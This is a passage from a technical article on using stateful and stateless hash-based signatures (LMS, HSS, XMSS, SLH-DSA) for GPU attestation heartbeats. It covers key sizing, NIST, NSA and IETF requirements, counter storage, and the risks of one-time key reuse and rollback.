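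Each additional level doubles the time. Scaling up the measurements from ten levels gives the following estimates for larger LMS and HSS keys on the same processor:

| Key | Signature (bytes) | Hashes before the first signature | Time on the Cortex-M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 levels, base 16 | 2,828 | 1.05 billion | 6.4 hours |
| 20 levels, base 256 | 1,772 | 9.1 billion | 2.1 days |
| 25 levels, base 16 | 2,988 | 34 billion | 8.5 days |
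| 25 levels, base 256 | 1,932 | 291 billion | 68 days |
| 15 + 15 levels, base 256 | 3,284 | 568 million | 3.2 hours |
| 10 + 10 + 10 levels, base 256 | 4,472 | 27 million | 9 minutes |

A data centre GPU could include a hash circuit that finishes a hash every 64 clock cycles at 500 MHz. It would compute 7.8 million hashes a second, about 160 times as many as the Cortex-M4, but would need ten hours to build a 25-level tree in base 256, or 72 minutes in base 16. Several circuits can share the work because the leaves don't depend on one another, but a factory would be unlikely to accept ten hours per chip.

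If demand is only slightly above 2²⁰ signatures, as in the GPU example, two separate 20-level keys are more efficient than one 25-level key. Together they can make 2.1 million signatures. Creating them takes 18 billion hashes, a sixteenth as many as the 25-level key needs, and each signature is 160 bytes smaller. The verifier has to accept both public keys.

### A key with two layers of fifteen levels

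A two-layer HSS key with 15 levels on each layer suits most heartbeats. Each signature contains an LMS signature on the message, another on the root of the bottom tree, the bottom tree's public key and a field for the number of layers. In base 256, that is 1,612 + 1,612 + 56 + 4 = 3,284 bytes.

The top tree and the first bottom tree have 65,536 leaves in total, so the chip does 1/512 of the initial work that a single tree with 25 levels would need, and the key allows 32 times as many signatures. The hash circuit described above would finish this initial work in 73 seconds.

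The chip must then have the next bottom tree ready by the time it has made 32,768 signatures. It can spread out this work by computing one leaf of the next tree every time it signs. A leaf takes 8,670 hashes, which even the Cortex-M4 would compute in less than a fifth of a second, so it could keep up with one signature per second. NIST forbids signing a bottom tree's root twice, because an attacker who disturbs the chip during the second signing could make it sign something else with the same one-time key.

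An uneven split such as 10 + 20 gives the same budget but requires more work at the start. Three layers of ten levels need even less work than two layers of fifteen but add 1,188 bytes to each signature, a tradeoff that may suit a chip with no hash circuit. HSS also lets the designer choose a different base for each layer. With base 256 on top and base 16 below, the signature grows to 4,340 bytes, but the bottom trees, which the chip must keep building for as long as it signs, take about an eighth of the work they would with base 256.

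### How fast the chip can sign

In the tests by Campos and colleagues, signing with LMS with ten levels in base 16 took 3.8 billion cycles, or 23 seconds at 168 MHz, almost exactly as long as creating the key. They had left out techniques that store parts of the tree, so the processor rebuilt the whole tree for each signature. With two layers of five levels, which have the same signature budget, signing took 269 million cycles, or 1.6 seconds. Verification with the single tree took only 2.7 million cycles (16 milliseconds) in base 16 and 22 million (133 milliseconds) in base 256, and it would be much faster on a server.

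A real design would store some of the tree. Storing every node takes 2 MB for a tree with 15 levels, 64 MB for 20 and 2 GB for 25. The nodes of a finished tree are not secret, so they can be stored in ordinary memory outside the isolated part of the chip. Tampering with them there would make new signatures invalid but would not let anyone forge signatures.

A chip with less memory can store a few dozen nodes and compute the others shortly before it needs them. With 20 levels, it has to compute roughly ten leaves per signature, which takes about a fifth of a second on the Cortex-M4 in base 16 and just under two seconds in base 256. The secret keys in the 2025 benchmark data grow from 1,377 bytes at ten levels to 2,577 at twenty, presumably because they include such stored nodes. wolfSSL's *wolfCrypt implementations of LMS/HSS and XMSS/XMSSMT signatures* describes a build of the company's XMSS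 library that uses less memory but signs much more slowly.

Dedicated circuits can make signing much faster. By 2019, engineers had added XMSS accelerators to a RISC-V processor on an Intel Cyclone V FPGA (a reprogrammable chip) and could sign in under 10 milliseconds, more than 42 times faster than in software alone. In *A Unified Hardware Architecture for Stateful and Stateless Hash-Based Key/Signature Generations*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) fitted LMS, XMSS and SPHINCS+, the scheme from which SLH-DSA derives, into one design on an Artix-7 FPGA. Measured by circuit area multiplied by running time, their design is up to 4 times better at signing than earlier LMS designs and up to 11 times better than earlier XMSS designs. A chipmaker that is unsure which scheme its customers will want could therefore support all three without building three separate circuits.

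On a chip with such hardware, signing speed should not determine the choice between these keys at one heartbeat per minute, or even one per second.

### What NIST requires of the hardware

NIST wrote SP 800-208 for US federal agencies, but companies that sell to them must follow it too. It allows key generation and signing only inside a hardware module whose physical security meets Level 3 or higher of the four levels in FIPS 140, the US standard for such modules. The module must prevent free changes to its software and contain its own source of randomness. It must also advance its counter and save the new value before releasing a signature, a requirement covered in the next section.

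Most of the complaints have been about the ban on exporting private keys, even in encrypted form, because a company that signs firmware wants a backup in case its module fails. The ban is much less of a problem for attestation, because a chip's attestation key has no use once the chip fails, and a copy elsewhere would let somebody impersonate the chip.

The export ban prevents a fast factory machine from building a tall tree and loading the private key into the chip. SP 800-208 also requires every module that signs to be able to generate keys of the same kind. The chip therefore has to compute the 291 billion hashes itself, which is another reason to prefer layers.

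NIST plans to relax the ban on key export. Moody (2024) announced in *Update on SP 800-208* that a revision would permit export with protections, and in April 2025 NIST's *Stateful Hash-Based Signatures* described the revision as in progress. It was still unfinished a year later, according to ICMC's *Making Stateful Hash-Based Signatures Usable* (2026), the notice for a conference talk on the plans. It isn't clear yet whether the new rules will let a factory load keys into chips.

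SP 800-208 is mainly for applications that need a new signature scheme soon, will be in use for a long time, and can't practically switch to another scheme after deployment. Firmware updates fit this description well, because a device may carry the same verification code for decades. Heartbeats fit it less well, because the verifier is usually a server that its owner can update, and because a new scheme is less urgent now that ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are standards. But a chip whose signing circuit is fixed in silicon may be unable to switch, and "mainly" does not exclude other uses. A heartbeat key in a validated module would comply with SP 800-208, even though NIST had other uses in mind. Validation may be harder, since the part of a GPU that signs would have to qualify as a Level 3 module.

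### What the NSA allows

The US National Security Agency (NSA) sets stricter rules for national security systems, which include most systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (NSA, 2024) lists LMS and XMSS only for signing firmware and software. It does not allow HSS, XMSS^MT, or SLH-DSA.

A heartbeat is not a firmware signature, even if it reports which firmware the chip runs. The NSA also expects to evaluate commercial products only for verifying LMS and XMSS signatures, so a GPU that signed with LMS would have no obvious route to approval. Even if the agency accepted LMS for heartbeats, the ban on layers would limit the designer to a single tree of at most 25 levels, enough for one signature a minute but not one a second.

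ML-DSA is the right choice for chips that sign often in national security systems. The NSA approves its strongest version for every kind of signature, and suggests ML-DSA for software signing that needs more signatures than one LMS or XMSS key can reasonably supply. Stern (2026), in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, lists the same limits on LMS and XMSS for the NSA and expects no major revisions to the rules during the transition to quantum-resistant cryptography. New equipment for national security systems has to be quantum-resistant from 2027, so a chipmaker that hopes to sell to the Pentagon has little reason to sign frequent attestations with LMS.

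The NSA's position also keeps stateful schemes in use where engineers might otherwise drop them. When NIST announced its revision, Simo Sorce of Red Hat asked on the same mailing list why anyone should make LMS easier to use now that SLH-DSA exists. Jeff Andersen replied that the NSA's rules don't allow a stateless hash-based scheme. His argument applies to firmware, but for heartbeats the rules exclude both stateful and stateless hash-based schemes.

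### What the IETF advises

In RFC 10033, non-binding guidance that the IETF published in September 2026, Wiggers and colleagues write that stateful schemes are not general-purpose signature schemes. Their warning about unrestricted numbers of signatures applies directly to a chip that answers every request. It applies less strongly to a chip that signs on a fixed schedule or has a rate limit, or to a key whose budget exceeds what the chip could physically sign.

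The requirement that stateless alternatives be too slow or too large is harder to meet. A server GPU with a fast network connection will rarely meet it, because ML-DSA is usually fast and small enough. A designer may still prefer LMS because it depends only on a hash function, but RFC 10033 doesn't list that among its reasons, and SLH-DSA has the same advantage. The case for a stateful heartbeat key is strongest on a small chip that already has a hash circuit and a protected counter but no room for a second signature scheme.

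### When the key runs out

The chip has to stop signing once it has used its last one-time key. Wiggers and colleagues suggest that the operator should have to acknowledge an advance warning of this, and that the warning shouldn't be easy to skip.

The simplest preparation is to install several keys at the factory. The manufacturer certifies them all, and the chip moves on to the next when one runs out of signatures. An LMS public key takes only 56 bytes, so a server can store a few for each chip. Certificates take up more storage, and no standard format puts several stateful keys into one certificate. Spare keys also need space on the chip, because SP 800-208 requires a separate random seed and identifier for every LMS tree, which together take 48 bytes with 32-byte hashes.

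Alternatively, the chip can create a new key when it needs one and sign the new public key with the old one. This uses only one signature, but the chip must make it before the old key runs out. It should keep a few one-time keys in reserve that ordinary requests can't use, and start early, since a new tree may take hours to build. A related method for root certificates puts a hash of the next root key in each certificate, so that verifiers recognise that key when it arrives. Wiggers and colleagues object that rotation only moves the problem to the certificate system, which has to record the new key and inform every verifier. Rotation also can't make a key safe again once it has signed two messages with the same one-time key, because an attacker able to forge its signatures could endorse a successor of their own.

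Both methods fail if the verifier can't accept a new key. Many small devices store the public keys they trust in ROM, which is fixed when the chip is made, or in fuses, tiny links that the factory burns once. This protects the keys from tampering but also means they can't be replaced. A cloud verifier can replace its keys. But if a controller on the server's circuit board checks the GPU before letting it start, and stores the GPU's public key in fuses, every key the GPU will ever use must be there from the beginning.

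Fuses can also restrict the GPU. If its secret seed is in fuses, the GPU can't replace it, and each spare key needs 48 bytes, or 384 more fuses. A chip that runs a stateful scheme must have rewritable protected memory for its counter, so it might be able to store new seeds there, unless that memory was designed to hold only a counter.

If a chip added trees only as it needed them, its signatures would keep growing. The last one-time key of each tree would sign the root of the next, so the verifier could keep using the original public key, but every signature would have to carry the whole chain. A chip that started with one tree of 15 levels in base 256 and signed once a minute would need a new tree every 23 days. After five years it would be on its 81st tree, with signatures of 135 kB, compared with a constant 3.3 kB for the two-layer key. HSS verifiers would have started rejecting the signatures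 long before then, because the standard allows only eight layers.

Wiggers and colleagues reject such chains partly because verification time would vary, which is a problem for a chip that must start up within a fixed time but matters little for a server checking heartbeats. Their other objection, which applies to any verifier, is that the chip would use the same keys to sign ordinary messages and new trees, although signing a new tree calls for much more caution. In HSS the chip signs a root the same way it signs a message. If an attacker could get the chip to sign a "message" that was really the public key of the attacker's own tree, a verifier that accepted growing chains would trust everything the attacker signed with that tree.

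If none of these options is available, the chip can no longer attest, and the operator may have to retire it where customers or regulators insist on attestation. That would waste a working GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars, so the operator should slow the heartbeats when the key runs low. The last tenth of a key with 20 levels lasts 73 days at one signature a minute, but 12 years at one an hour.

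## Keeping a one-time key from being used twice

A chip whose key is large enough that it won't run out of signatures can still sign two different messages with the same one-time key. This can happen if the chip loses power at the wrong moment or its counter returns to an earlier value. Anyone who has both signatures can then forge others.

### Why two signatures are enough

The toy Winternitz key from the first section shows how such a forgery works. It signs two message digits and two checksum digits, all in base 4, and the chip has already used it to sign the message digits 1 and 2. Suppose the chip uses it again to sign 3 and 1. Their checksum is (3 − 3) + (3 − 1) = 2, which is written as the digits 0 and 2.

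| | First message digit | Second message digit | Checksum, high digit | Checksum, low digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on 1 and 2 | H(x₀) | H²(x₁) | x₂ | H³(x₃) |
| Signature on 3 and 1 | H³(x₀) | H(x₁) | x₂ | H²(x₃) |
| Earliest value on each chain | H(x₀) | H(x₁) | x₂ | H²(x₃) |
| Needed to sign 2 and 2 | H²(x₀) | H²(x₁) | x₂ | H²(x₃) |

To sign the digits 2 and 2, whose checksum is also 2, an attacker takes the earlier of the two revealed values on each chain and hashes each of the two message values once more. Neither signature is enough alone, because each starts too far along one of the chains. The attacker can also sign 1 and 3, or 2 and 1, for a total of three of the 14 messages that the chip never signed.

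In a real scheme, the digits come from hashing the message together with a random value, which the signature includes. A forger can't pick the digits directly but can choose the random value. Fluhrer (2023) explains in *Oops, I did it again revisited; another look at reusing one-time signatures* that the forger can write any false report and try random values until the hash has digits they can sign.

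In 2016 Leon Groot Bruinderink and Andreas Hülsing estimated that, for 32-byte hashes, a forger would have to hash about 2³⁵ values in base 16 and 2²⁰ in base 256. As a simplification, they treated the checksum digits as independent of the message digits, which they aren't. Fluhrer instead calculated the exact number for many random pairs of messages. The number varies because two very different hashes usually reveal more of the chains than two similar ones. In base 256 it is at most 2⁴⁰ for about one pair in five, and it exceeds the 2016 estimate for about 99.8% of pairs. Base 16 is the strongest option Fluhrer tested, but even then only 1.4% of pairs would require 2⁸⁰ hashes or more.

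Reuse is therefore less disastrous than the 2016 figures suggest, but still far from safe. A GPU that computes ten billion hashes a second can compute 2⁴⁰ hashes in under two minutes, and a thousand such GPUs can compute 2⁶⁰ in 32 hours. The people with a motive to forge a GPU's reports may well own that many.

Using a one-time key to sign the same message twice would be harmless if the random value were also the same, because the chip would produce the same signature. An attesting chip can't rely on this, since each request contains a new nonce and LMS draws a new random value for every signature.

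Wiggers and colleagues point out that elliptic-curve signatures have a similar weakness, because the signer must use a different secret number for each signature. Repeating that number reveals the whole private key, while reusing an index in the bottom tree of an LMS key exposes only that index. But an elliptic-curve signer can avoid repeats without storing any state between signatures.

In a layered key, reusing a one-time key does more damage higher up. A forger who can exploit a reused key in the top tree can substitute their own bottom tree. After a single reuse, Fluhrer's method gives the forger half the leaves of that bottom tree, or 16,384 indices if it has 15 levels.

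### Update the counter before releasing the signature

Wiggers and colleagues require the signer to update its state irrevocably before it releases a signature. If a chip released the signature first and lost power before the update, its counter would still show the key as unused. If the chip updates first, a power failure between the two steps only wastes one key. SP 800-208 has the same rule and adds that the module must not accept another request until it has stored the new value.

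Wiggers and colleagues also ask for four properties that database engineers call ACID: atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability.

Updates to the key counter must be atomic, meaning that each one happens completely or not at all. Suppose a chip stores its counter in two bytes and moves from 255 to 256, which changes the bytes from 00 FF to 01 00. If it writes the low byte first and then loses power, it will find 00 00 when it restarts, and every key it has used will look new. A safer design writes the new value in a different place, along with a check code, and leaves the old value alone until the new one is complete. After a power failure, the chip uses the highest value with a correct check code. If every value is missing or damaged, the chip must stop signing and never treat the counter as zero.

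Consistency means the state always moves from one valid value to the next. A layered key can lose consistency when the chip moves to a new bottom tree, because the chip must both replace the tree's seed and reset the position within the tree to 0. If it saved the position first and lost power before replacing the seed, it would start again from key 0 of the old tree. A single counter for the whole layered key avoids this because it never goes back to 0.

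Isolation prevents two operations from interfering with each other. If two verifiers send requests at the same moment and two parts of the chip both read the counter as 2, both will sign with key 2. The chip has to finish updating the counter for one request before reading it for the next.

Durability means that a completed update survives a crash or loss of power. This is hard to guarantee because the operating system holds recent writes in memory and the disk may hold them again in its own cache, as McGrew, Kampanakis and colleagues describe in *State Management for Hash-Based Signatures*. The cryptography company PQShield warns in *Deploying hash-based signatures with IETF guidance* that a counter update can disappear in a power failure even after the computer has told the disk to commit it. McGrew and colleagues recommend reading the value back from the storage itself, which takes extra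 time. A chip with its own memory has fewer of these layers, but its designer still has to check that a write reported as complete is not still waiting in a buffer.

### When the owner gains from a failure

A firmware vendor wants its counter to be right because it has nothing to gain from forged signatures on its firmware, and it can lock its signing module in a guarded room. An attesting chip may sit in a server whose owner controls the power, the clock and all storage outside the chip. The owner may also profit from a false report, for example one that places a smuggled GPU in a permitted country or leaves out a large training run. A forger who can make the chip use a one-time key twice doesn't need to extract the private key.

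Failures that would be rare accidents in the vendor's guarded room must therefore count as possible attacks on an attesting chip. The most serious is rollback, in which stored state returns to an earlier value and spent keys look unused. Encrypting the state doesn't prevent this, because an old encrypted copy is as genuine as the current one, so the chip needs a record that can't return to an earlier value.

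Interrupted writes are more dangerous when an attacker controls the chip's power. A fault that a random power failure would cause once in a million signatures may be easy to cause on purpose, so a designer can't dismiss it as improbable.

Cloning a signing key creates two copies with separate counters, so each copy will sign with one-time keys that the other has used. Cloning is mainly a problem for software. McGrew and colleagues warn that copying a virtual machine also copies any signing key inside it, and Wiggers and colleagues expect this to become more common as users move work to the cloud. An attestation key should therefore stay out of any virtual machine that an operator can copy or restore. A chip that generates its own key and never exports it is much safer. If NIST's planned revision lets factories load keys into chips, a factory error could put the same key into two chips, and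 their first signatures would use the same one-time key.

Engineers disagree about whether to store the counter separately from the secret seed. In the mailing-list discussion that followed Moody's announcement of the revision, Sebastien Riou of PQShield proposed separating them because the seed never changes, so on its own it can be backed up as easily as an ordinary key. Simo Sorce objected that separation makes it easier to combine the seed with the wrong counter. An attesting chip may have to separate them anyway, since fuses can hold a seed but not a counter that changes every minute. To avoid the mismatch Sorce described, the chip must then be able to check that the counter it reads is the latest one.

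If a chip chooses its one-time keys by time, changing its clock can make it reuse them. Changing the clock can also defeat a rate limit, which would let someone use up the chip's one-time keys.

### Where to keep the counter

Fuses give the strongest protection against rollback, because a burned fuse can't be restored. The simplest fuse counter burns one fuse per step, so its value is the number of burned fuses. But a chip typically has only a few thousand fuses to spare, and one signature a minute would use up 4,000 of them in less than three days. Fuses therefore suit a counter that advances only once or twice a day.

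Flash memory can hold much larger numbers but wears out. After writing to an area, a chip must erase the whole sector containing it, often 4 kB, before it can write there again. A sector typically survives 10,000 to 100,000 erasures. If the chip signed once a minute and erased and rewrote the same sector for every signature, the sector could wear out in one to ten weeks.

The usual solution is to write each new value after the last one and erase only when the sector is full. With eight bytes per entry, four for the counter and four for a check code, a 4 kB sector holds 512 entries. The chip alternates between two sectors so that one holds a valid value while the other is being erased. Five years at one signature a minute then require 5,137 erasures, or about 2,570 per sector, which even the less durable flash can withstand. At one signature a second, the chip would need 32 sectors, only 128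 kB in total, to keep each below 10,000 erasures.

A counter should be the only thing the chip has to write to flash at every signature. Many implementations also save tree nodes to build the next authentication path faster. McGrew and colleagues calculate that one common method stores up to 1,664 bytes of these nodes for a tree with 16 levels, compared with four bytes for the index. Writing all of them at every signature would wear out the flash far sooner. The chip can instead keep the nodes in RAM and recompute them after a power failure.

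Small controllers often have on-chip flash, but GPUs generally don't, because flash is difficult to build with the newest manufacturing processes. A GPU would usually have to keep its counter in a separate flash chip on the circuit board, where the owner can physically access it. Ordinary external flash is therefore unsafe for storing the counter, even if the GPU encrypts and authenticates everything it stores there.

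Some flash chips contain a protected counter that can only increase. The manufacturer gives the GPU and the flash chip a shared secret key. To read the counter, the GPU sends a nonce, and the flash chip returns the counter value with an authentication code computed over both. The GPU then increases the counter with a similar authenticated command and waits for confirmation before it releases a signature. If someone replaces the flash chip, the new one won't have the key, and the GPU should not sign.

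The security of this arrangement depends on a second, cheaper chip, whose designers may have spent less on protecting its secrets. The designer should also check how many times the counter can be increased before it wears out, since one meant for occasional firmware updates may not last if it is increased every minute.

Cooper and colleagues mention another kind of hardware counter, which advances every time the chip reads it. Taking the index directly from such a counter leaves no gap between reading the old value and storing the new one, so a failed signing attempt wastes a key but can't cause one to be reused.

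### Writing at every signature

The simplest way to manage the index is to store the next counter value and check that the write succeeded before releasing each signature. At one signature a minute, this requires 525,960 writes a year.

McGrew and colleagues put the delay at several milliseconds per signature, which is negligible for a heartbeat. An unexpected restart wastes at most one one-time key, so someone who restarted the chip every 30 seconds would need 32 years to exhaust a 25-level key this way. If the chip has a counter that can withstand the writes, there is little reason to do anything more complicated.

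The remaining risk is that a write fails and the chip doesn't detect it. With half a million writes a year, there are many chances for this to happen, especially if someone is interfering with the power supply.

### Reserving blocks

A chip can write less often by reserving many keys at once, a method that McGrew and colleagues call state reservation. If the chip reserves 1,024 keys at a time and its counter is at 0, it first stores 1,024. It can then sign with keys 0 to 1,023 while tracking its position in ordinary memory. When it has used them all, it stores 2,048 and continues. At one signature a minute, it makes about 514 writes a year.

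After a restart, the chip has lost its position in the current block, so it skips to the stored value and reserves a new block. This may waste almost a whole block, but it never reuses a key. If the chip restarts once a day, its 1,440 daily signatures take two blocks, or 2,048 keys. Over five years, it uses 3.74 million keys to make 2.63 million signatures, which is well within the capacity of a key with 25 levels. Smaller blocks of 256 keys would reduce the total to 2.80 million but require six writes a day instead of two.

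The chip should not recover unused keys at an orderly shutdown by writing the true position back to storage. Doing so would move the stored counter backwards, and a chip that permits this at shutdown has no firm defence against rollback at other times.

Repeated restarts are a much greater threat here than when the chip writes at every signature. If each restart uses up 1,024 keys, a 25-level key lasts for only 32,768 restarts, or eleven days at one restart every 30 seconds. Either a malicious owner or a faulty power supply could cause this. The chip should reserve a block only when somebody requests a signature, so that restarts alone use up no keys. It can also start with a block of 16 and double the size each time it fills one, up to 1,024. Restarts at that rate would then take about two years to exhaust the same key, and a chip that stays on would soon write infrequently again.

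Several processors can share one key if each receives different blocks. In the NIST discussion, Sorce suggested this for separate signing modules, and it would also suit a GPU package with more than one signing engine. But each engine must get its blocks from the same protected counter, or two of them could reserve the same one-time keys.

Auditors should check whether reserving a block of leaf indices satisfies SP 800-208. NIST requires the module to store "the incremented leaf index" before each signature, whereas a chip that reserves a block stores a higher index in advance. This is arguably safer than the required method, but a validation laboratory might read the wording strictly.

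### Building a new tree at every restart

Layered keys allow a different kind of reservation, which McGrew and colleagues also describe. The chip keeps the top tree's seed and counter in protected non-volatile memory, but keeps its current bottom tree only in volatile memory. After each restart, the chip picks a random seed and builds a new bottom tree. It then advances the top counter, signs the new root with a key from the top tree and starts signing attestations, which it counts only in volatile memory. After a power failure, it can't reuse any key from the old bottom tree because the seed no longer exists.

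This suits a chip whose busy signing processor has no protected memory. A small, well-guarded component can hold the top tree and sign just once per restart. A top tree with 15 levels allows one restart every 80 minutes for five years. With daily restarts, even fuses could hold the top counter, since five years would take only 1,826 of them. McGrew and colleagues suggest that a top tree with 20 levels should be enough for general software. They say it would last more than a century at one use per hour and nearly two years at one use per second, but the second figure is actually for one use per minute.

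The chip has to build the new tree before it can attest. The hash circuit described in the previous section would take 36 seconds for a 15-level tree in base 256, but only about a second for a 10-level tree. At one signature a minute, the smaller tree lasts 17 hours, and then the chip needs another. To save time, McGrew and colleagues allow a chip to prepare the next tree in advance and store its private key, as long as it erases the stored copy before using the tree. This brings back some of the danger, because the chip could use the same tree twice if a copy survives.

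HSS fits this method better than XMSS^MT because a bottom tree in HSS doesn't depend on which top key will sign it. In XMSS^MT, a bottom tree's position is part of the input to its hashes, so if the top counter skips a value after a fault, the chip has to discard the finished tree and build another.

Random bottom trees don't protect against rollback of the top counter. After a rollback, the chip would sign two different roots with one top key, and the forger could create many false reports instead of one. The method therefore needs fewer protected writes, but a failure in any of them does more damage. McGrew and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't solve the cloning problem and propose replacing the top tree with a stateless scheme, which is another way to certify short-lived keys.

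Frequent restarts can also exhaust the top tree. With 15 levels and one restart every 30 seconds, it would last eleven days, the same as the 25-level key with blocks of 1,024. Read literally, SP 800-208 also appears to rule out the method, because the chip never stores the bottom tree's index in non-volatile memory.

### Choosing the key by number or time

A signer doesn't need its own counter to choose keys if each message already has a unique number. Wiggers and colleagues give the example of software releases, where version 7 always uses key 7. The vendor only has to make sure it never signs two different releases as version 7.

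Numbering the heartbeats doesn't by itself prevent a one-time key from being used twice. If the chip assigns the numbers, it must store the last one, which is another counter. If the verifier assigns them, the chip must either keep a record, through restarts, of the numbers it has signed, or rely on the verifier never to issue the same number twice.

Using time to choose the key is more promising because time moves forward without anyone storing it. A chip could assign one key to each minute of its service life, which would take 2.63 million keys for five years. It could even assign eight keys to each minute, one for the heartbeat and seven for requests, and still fit within a 25-level tree. It would never use the keys for minutes when it was switched off.

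After a restart, the chip would send a trusted server a request for the time that includes a nonce. It would then wait until the next minute to sign, because it might have used the current minute's key before the restart. If the chip's clock has always been right, this method needs no writes to non-volatile memory.

That condition is hard to meet. Wiggers and colleagues say the signer's clock must be accurate and never move backwards. A fast clock is also dangerous, because if it was three minutes ahead before a restart and correct afterwards, the chip would reach the same three minutes again and reuse their keys. Wiggers and colleagues also require the chip to count its signatures in each time window, update the count before releasing each signature, and wait for the next window if it runs out of keys. A signer that needs ordinary time for other purposes may need a second clock, because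 ordinary clocks sometimes have to be set back.

An owner who controls the clock could violate these conditions deliberately. The chip could store the latest time at which it signed and refuse to sign for any earlier time, but then someone who set the clock forward by five years could make it skip its entire supply of keys. A chip that takes its time only from an authenticated server largely avoids this problem, but it can't attest when it can't reach that server. Wiggers and colleagues advise against the whole approach if a designer can't deal with these problems.

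Even so, unlike the other methods, tying keys to time lets the verifier know which index each heartbeat should have, so a forger who reused last Tuesday's key couldn't answer a request today with it. A sensible compromise is to choose the key by time and also keep a protected counter as a check, so that a failure of the clock or the storage alone can't cause reuse.

For a chip that signs once a minute for five years and restarts every day, the methods compare as follows:

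| Method | Protected writes | Message keys used or skipped | Most keys lost in one restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write at every signature | 2.63 million | 2.63 million | 1 |
| Reserve blocks of 1,024 | 3,652 | 3.74 million | 1,024 |
| New 10-level tree at each restart | 3,652 | 3.74 million | 1,024 |
| One key per minute | None if the clock is reliable | 2.63 million | One per minute until signing resumes |

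A new 10-level tree uses the same number of keys and writes as a reserved block of 1,024 keys, because the tree is itself such a block. The choice between them should depend on whether the signing processor can reach protected memory and how much damage a single rollback would do.

### Detecting a repeated index

A verifier that keeps every signature from a chip can detect reuse by looking for an index that appears twice with different messages. A repeated index with the same message may only mean that the network delivered the signature more than once. With a layered key, the verifier must also check that each top key has signed only one bottom tree.

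These records are small if the verifier keeps only a four-byte index and a 32-byte hash of each message. At one signature a minute, five years of records take 95 MB per chip, or 9.5 TB for 100,000 chips. Keeping the full signatures of the two-layer key from the previous section would take about 90 times as much storage. A verifier that receives all signatures in order can keep only the last index and reject any new report whose index isn't higher.

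If several verifiers check the same chip, each sees only part of the record, so a cloud customer won't notice if the chip used the same key for a regulator. To detect this reuse, the verifiers need a shared log. Wiggers and colleagues mention Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, as an example of a structure that could work.

Two valid signatures on different messages under one index mean that the chip reused a key, somebody stole its private key, or somebody broke the hash function. But the absence of such a pair doesn't rule out reuse. An owner who controls the network connection could withhold both of the chip's signatures and send the verifier only a forgery, so the log would contain that index just once. Checking the log for repeated indices works well for accidental reuse, where both signatures usually arrive, but it can't replace a protected counter when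 the owner is the suspected forger.

Detection also comes too late to prevent the harm, because the verifier can't recall copied signatures, and anyone who has both signatures can keep forging under that index. The verifier can refuse all further reports with that index, and should doubt any earlier ones. If the reused key was in the top tree, the same applies to every report from the bottom trees below it.

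The repeat is also a sign that the counter has failed, so other keys may have been exposed unnoticed. The safest response is to revoke the chip's certificate and find the cause before giving the chip a new key, since the same fault would probably affect that key too. Cooper and colleagues argue that revocation is even more important for stateful schemes than for others, but warn that revoking quickly and reliably is difficult in practice.

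### What silence means when the key is spent

A chip that has used all its keys looks from the outside like one that has lost power, lost its network connection or been moved to another country. A protocol that relies on heartbeats must specify in advance how to handle this case.

If the verifier accepts exhaustion as an excuse for not attesting, an owner with something to hide has a reason to exhaust the key on purpose. But a faulty script or a malicious customer could also use up the key, which would get an honest operator into trouble if the verifier treats exhaustion as a violation. The protocol therefore has to specify how a chip proves its key is spent, how long it may go without attesting, and who must act before that time is up.

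The chip can give some proof that it has run out of signatures by reserving its last one-time key for a final notice that says so. It signs the notice once, stores it and sends the same copy to everyone who asks, so it never needs another key. Because the notice contains no new nonce, it shows only that the signatures ran out at some point, not what firmware the chip runs or where it is today. A verifier can accept the notice as an explanation for missing heartbeats but not as a heartbeat.

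The verifier should also compare the notice with the last index it saw. If a chip with a 25-level key had reached index one million last week and reports today that the key is exhausted, it has used or skipped 32 million one-time keys in a few days. Normal operation can't explain that, but repeated restarts could if the chip reserves keys in blocks.

The size of the key should determine how strict the protocol is. At one signature a minute, a 20-level key will run out during the chip's life, so the verifier has to arrange a replacement before then. If a two-layer key with 30 levels runs out, something has gone wrong, and the protocol can require an inspection. An exhausted key can't sign for its successor, so the operator will need another way to identify the chip before certifying a new key.

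## Signing without state: the size and speed of SLH-DSA

A chip that signs with SLH-DSA has no counter for its owner to roll back, and its key won't run out of signatures in any realistic service life. But each signature is larger than one from a stateful key and usually takes far more hashing to make.

### How the chip makes one signature

The 128s parameter set has the smallest signatures in the standard. It uses 128-bit (16-byte) hashes, and the "s" stands for small. The private key contains two secret 16-byte values. The chip derives all its smaller keys from the first and uses the second to randomise its message hashes.

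To sign an attestation, the chip draws 16 random bytes and hashes them with the second secret and the message. The result, R, goes into the signature. The chip then hashes R, its public key and the message into a 30-byte digest. It uses 63 bits of the digest to choose one of 2⁶³ few-time keys and signs another 168 bits with that key.

The few-time keys use FORS (Forest of Random Subsets). In 128s, each FORS key has 14 sets of 4,096 secret values, with a Merkle tree over each set. The chip splits the 168 bits into 14 numbers between 0 and 4,095, one for each set. Each number selects a secret value from its set, and the chip releases that value with the 12 hashes of its authentication path. The verifier computes each tree's root from the released value and its path, then hashes the 14 roots together to get the FORS public key.

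The verifier still has to know that this FORS key belongs to the chip. The chip proves it with seven layers of trees, each tree holding 512 one-time keys. A one-time key in the bottom layer signs the FORS public key, a key in the next layer signs the root of that bottom tree, and so on up to the top root, which is part of the chip's public key. The chip builds the seven trees it needs from its seed and can discard them afterwards.

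Some of these one-time keys sign thousands of times during the chip's life. This is safe because each key always signs the same value, the root of the tree below it. The chip derives every tree from the same seed, so the root is the same each time the chip rebuilds the tree.

The signature contains R, 14 secret values with 12 path hashes each, seven one-time signatures of 35 values each, and 63 path hashes for the seven trees. That makes 1 + 182 + 245 + 63 = 491 values of 16 bytes, or 7,856 bytes, about half of which are the one-time signatures.

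A chip that already supports XMSS can reuse its hash circuit for SLH-DSA, but not all of its code, because NIST changed the details of the one-time signatures and trees. NIST advises designers not to let applications use these components outside SLH-DSA.

### Why an occasional repeat does no harm

The digest determines which FORS key signs a message, so two messages can be signed with the same key. For a chip that signs once a minute for five years, the chance of this ever happening is about one in 2.7 million. At one signature a second, it is about one in 740.

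If two signatures do use the same FORS key, an attacker learns two secret values in each of the 14 sets and can combine them in 2¹⁴ ways, out of 2¹⁶⁸ possible combinations. A random digest therefore has one chance in 2¹⁵⁴ of selecting only values the attacker knows. It must also select the same FORS key, which has one chance in 2⁶³. The attacker would have to try about 2²¹⁷ digests to forge a signature, which is far harder than inverting a 128-bit hash. By comparison, 2⁴⁰ attempts can be enough after two signatures with one Winternitz key.

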